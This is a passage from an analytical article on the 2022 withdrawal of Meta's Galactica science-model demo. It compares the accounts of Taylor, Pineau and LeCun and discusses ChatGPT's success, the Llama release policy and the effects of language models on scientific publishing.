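The team had also wanted to learn what scientists would ask, because real questions are useful for fine-tuning. Taylor complained that journalists had instead asked about things outside the model's domain, though he added that the team "should have known better". The complaint is only partly fair, because Ernest Davis had asked about measuring the gravitational constant, which is well within the domain of a science model.

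Taylor was less apologetic in his later interview with Lambert, who also thought the backlash was overblown. He said that language models were not a priority at Meta in 2022 and that his team was competing with perhaps 200 people at OpenAI. The team could have waited for OpenAI to release something and then followed with an open version, an approach that later worked for Meta's Llama models, but it wanted to be first. It released the demo knowing that this might be premature and that the public might not be ready for one, "especially with the Meta branding".

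He now thinks they took much more risk than they should have, though he also thinks Galactica could have succeeded with better luck. A better model would not have helped, in his view, because people still associated Meta with the 2016 election.

Critics had called Galactica "ungrounded", meaning that its words had no connection to the things they described. Taylor replied by pointing to a task in which the model read a molecule's structure, written as a line of text, and produced its chemical name. When it was about to write "amino", its attention (the part of the program that weighs earlier text when predicting the next token) was on the relevant part of the molecule. Nobody had trained it specifically for this task. This is decent evidence that the model had learned some real chemistry, but it doesn't address the invented references. In those cases the user had given the model only a sentence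 that needed a citation, with no molecule or document to read from.

### Pineau: a research project that people took for a product

Around the first anniversary of the launch, Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica was "absolutely a research project" and was never meant to be a product. She said Meta had done "a low-key release", putting the model on GitHub while "the researcher tweeted about it", but people got so excited that their expectations far exceeded the research. Meta "probably misjudged" those expectations, she said, and if she were doing it again, "we would just manage the release".

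The description of a low-key release does not fit the evidence. Galactica had its own website, with a mission to organise science, and LeCun promoted it to his large following. *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work* quotes MIT Technology Review's description of it as a demo that Meta "had encouraged everyone to try out". The launch may have been modest compared with that of a commercial product, and perhaps Pineau had that comparison in mind.

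She also said that people had suddenly expected to use Galactica "to actually write your papers", which was not the intent. But LeCun had told people on launch day that it would generate a paper. Taylor told Lambert that the team had "immediate product integrations" in mind, and described the planned Overleaf tool as a "co-pilot for writing papers". So some of the expectation that Galactica would be a product came from Meta. Galactica could still have been a research project when the demo opened, but at least some of the people building it expected it to become part of a product soon.

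Pineau defended the model itself. She said people still asked her for it, and that it hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. The team's results on equations and on TruthfulQA give this some support, but those tests measured whether Galactica could recall or choose a correct answer. People had complained that it made things up when writing whole articles, and the tests did not measure how often it did that.

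### LeCun: the critics killed it

LeCun's view has changed the least. In August 2024, in an argument on X that Naik covered in an Analytics India Magazine newsletter, he blamed Gary Marcus, Michael Black and the software engineer Grady Booch for Galactica's end. Black replied that his criticism had been genuine and that LeCun had killed Galactica himself by promising that it would write papers with relevant references. When Black tested this, the model made up realistic-looking references. LeCun answered that negative reactions from scientists like Black had led to the shutdown: "In simple terms, *YOU* killed it."

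They seem to agree that the demo closed because of the criticism but disagree about whether the criticism was justified. Black has the stronger argument, because he had tested a specific claim and found that it failed. He anticipated the reply that it was only a demo, and asked whether the public could be expected to notice the difference given Meta's backing, the slick website and the heavy publicity.

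Black also thought Meta had found the right compromise by closing the demo and leaving the weights available. This made Galactica look like a research prototype rather than a Meta product, which is how Pineau says Meta had always wanted people to see it.

### Who closed the demo, and why?

| | Who decided | Why the demo closed | What was mainly at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | The Papers with Code team, without FAIR's management or the public-relations staff | The reaction had left the team distraught | Hostile critics |
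| Pineau | Meta, with no person or group named | To make sure people "were not misled into using it" | A gap between expectations and the research, which Meta misjudged |
| Taylor | Not stated | Not sure he is able to discuss it | An overstretched team that took too much risk, and overblown criticism |

LeCun's and Pineau's explanations could both be true. A distressed team might have decided to close the demo, and its managers might have agreed because they were worried about misleading people. LeCun gave his explanation within days, but he didn't manage the team. Pineau was one of the managers, but she gave hers a year later, in an interview about the lessons Meta had learned, where a responsible-sounding reason would have been welcome.

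Taylor's comments make it harder to accept either version as complete. He told Lambert, in cruder terms, that people would be astonished if they knew "the true reasons" the demo came down. A team's distress doesn't seem astonishing, and neither does a wish not to mislead people, which Pineau had already discussed in public. It's also odd that Taylor was unsure whether he could talk about a decision that, according to LeCun, his own team had made.

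Taylor's hint suggests that LeCun's account, the only one to specify who decided, leaves something out. The team may have faced pressure from inside or outside Meta that neither LeCun nor Pineau mentioned. Or it may have gone through something worse than the public saw, since Taylor also called the experience traumatizing. His hint is too vague to support either guess.

All three have since left Meta. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists LeCun as executive chairman of the startup Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs and a professor at New York University. Pineau left in 2025, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Taylor was working on a startup when he spoke to Lambert.

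### Why did ChatGPT do better?

LeCun did not attribute ChatGPT's success to its technology. In January 2023 he told reporters and executives that it was "nothing revolutionary", though "well put together" (Carpenter, 2023, *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative.'*). Carpenter noted that AI researchers generally agreed with LeCun, but thought he underrated the importance of the finished product. ChatGPT had "attained a certain threshold of reliability" and was pleasant to use, whereas BlenderBot 3 and Galactica had mostly brought Meta bad press.

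Taylor also gave much of the credit to the chat interface. Galactica was a base model and worked best when a prompt looked like the start of a document, whereas ChatGPT's users could just ask for what they wanted. Lambert recalled that Galactica failed if someone simply asked it for a poem about a sad goldfish, but did well if the request was laid out as a heading.

Taylor also pointed to reputation. He thought the breakthrough was always going to come from a company with less baggage than a large technology firm. This is plausible, but the effect of reputation is hard to separate from that of the products themselves. OpenAI presented a general chatbot, which had many uses even if it sometimes invented facts, while Meta presented a tool for scientific knowledge, where a false reference defeats the purpose. Warnings don't explain the different receptions, because both companies had said that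 their models could produce convincing falsehoods.

Marcus has suggested that ChatGPT's success changed LeCun's opinion of language models. He argues in *The false glorification of Yann LeCun* that LeCun was still promoting Meta's models as "amazing work" in November 2022 and turned sharply against the technology only after Galactica failed and ChatGPT "ate his lunch". Marcus is hardly neutral, as he has feuded with LeCun for years and accused him of taking credit for other people's criticisms.

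LeCun's tone changed, but his position is not obviously inconsistent. In 2025 he called language models useful tools, and a dead end only for someone trying to reach human-level intelligence (Digital Watch, *Steering the future of AI*, 2025). He could believe that and still think Galactica was a good writing aid.

### What changed with Llama

Meta's next big language model, Llama, came out on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said the company was "publicly releasing" it, but researchers had to apply for the weights. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that, to prevent misuse, Meta would judge applications case by case and allow only non-commercial research.

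Meta's official reason for making researchers fill in a form was to protect other people from misuse of the model, but when LeCun was asked about the form, his reason was about protecting Meta from blame. He said that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face" and said it would destroy the fabric of society, according to VentureBeat.

However, Meta had already used a similar form, with nearly the same terms, for OPT-175B in May 2022, six months before Galactica. The terms now covered more models. The largest Llama had 65 billion parameters, about half as many as the largest Galactica, and under the OPT rules a model of that size would have been open to all. This makes LeCun's explanation believable. But Llama was also stronger for its size because it was trained on far more text than OPT-era models, and Meta might have been more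 careful with it anyway.

The restriction lasted about a week, until someone posted a download link on the anonymous forum 4chan and anyone could get the weights. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported that Meta said it would keep its open research practices. In July 2023, eight months after taking down Galactica's demo, the company released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed commercial use, which Galactica's had not. It also published a responsible-use guide with the model. Pineau had named the lack of such a guide as one of Galactica's faults.

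A guide probably would not have saved Galactica. The demo already had several warnings, and people were still misled or angry. A guide might have included instructions for checking the output, which the warnings lacked, but scientists would have had to read it.

Galactica may have had more influence through the people who built it. A different group built the first Llama, with 12 of its 13 people in Paris, according to LeCun in the Digital Watch transcript. But members of the Galactica team went on to lead Llama's fine-tuning. Taylor told Lambert that they were "quite scarred by hallucinations" and wanted models to "know what they don't know". They therefore argued for reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and it becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The score can penalise an answer that sounds right but is wrong.

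Taylor said many senior people at Meta considered reinforcement learning a dead end at the time. He thinks the Llama 2 results vindicated his side of the argument, because much of the improvement in helpfulness and harmlessness came from reinforcement learning. He is not a neutral judge, and a more helpful model does not necessarily make up less. Still, of the three accounts, his gives the clearest example of Galactica's failure changing how Meta built a model, as well as how it released one.

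### Did language models harm scientific publishing?

In the August 2024 argument, LeCun also claimed that, contrary to the critics' predictions, the availability of language models had not hurt the scientific publication system, "let alone destroyed" it, and had if anything been helpful. If he is right, the alarm over Galactica was misplaced.

Naik recounts that Black had called Galactica "potentially distorting and dangerous for science", warned of a flow of fake papers and asked for new ethics rules for publication. He had not predicted destruction, so the fact that journals still functioned in 2024 doesn't refute his warning. A proper test would count how many published papers cite works that don't exist, or repeat errors that came from a model, and compare the numbers with those before 2022. Neither LeCun nor Black offered such a count in the exchange Naik describes.

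Some later evidence favours Black. In 2026 the blog jilltxt recommended psychologist Dorothy Bishop's checklist for reviewers because, it said, so many papers are now bad science that language models have made look good. This is very close to what Black feared. But it is an experienced reader's impression, not a measurement, and some of those papers would have been bad without AI.

Later models also had the same underlying fault. Lambert said that for six to twelve months he had been asking models to explain DPO, a fairly recent method of fine-tuning, and that none without internet access had got it right. They "just make up nonsense", he said. Models have the least text to learn from on new research, which is also what scientists most need to look up.

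There is also evidence that language models help. Taylor said he used Anthropic's Claude much more than Google because it was better at combining information, and Black told LeCun that he used language models in his own research and wanted more work on them. By 2026 prominent scientists were describing AI as a foundation of scientific discovery, while others worried about its effect on the literature. Both could be right, since AI can help people make discoveries and also fill journals with unreliable papers.

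None of this is strong evidence of what Galactica would have done. Its demo was open for about three days, and scientists afterwards mostly took up other companies' chatbots, many of which could search the web. If those chatbots have damaged the scientific literature, Black was right about the general danger, but keeping Galactica's demo online might have added very little to it. A lack of damage from them wouldn't show that Galactica was safe either, because it was a base model with no search engine.

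*Galactica's dis-assemblage*, the most detailed academic study of the episode, deals with possible effects rather than measured ones. Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025) trace the gap between Meta's publicity and the model's output to how Galactica worked. They argue that language models cannot do strong abduction, which is reasoning from puzzling observations to a new hypothesis that would explain them. They also worry that if such models determine how scientific information is ordered, researchers will make fewer of the chance finds that often lead to discoveries.

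The argument about abduction looks weaker now that AI is central to research. The worry about ordering information fits Galactica better, and its makers partly shared it. The planned Overleaf tool would have suggested citations inside scientists' manuscripts, and Taylor told Lambert that their main worry about it was that the model would favour already famous papers.
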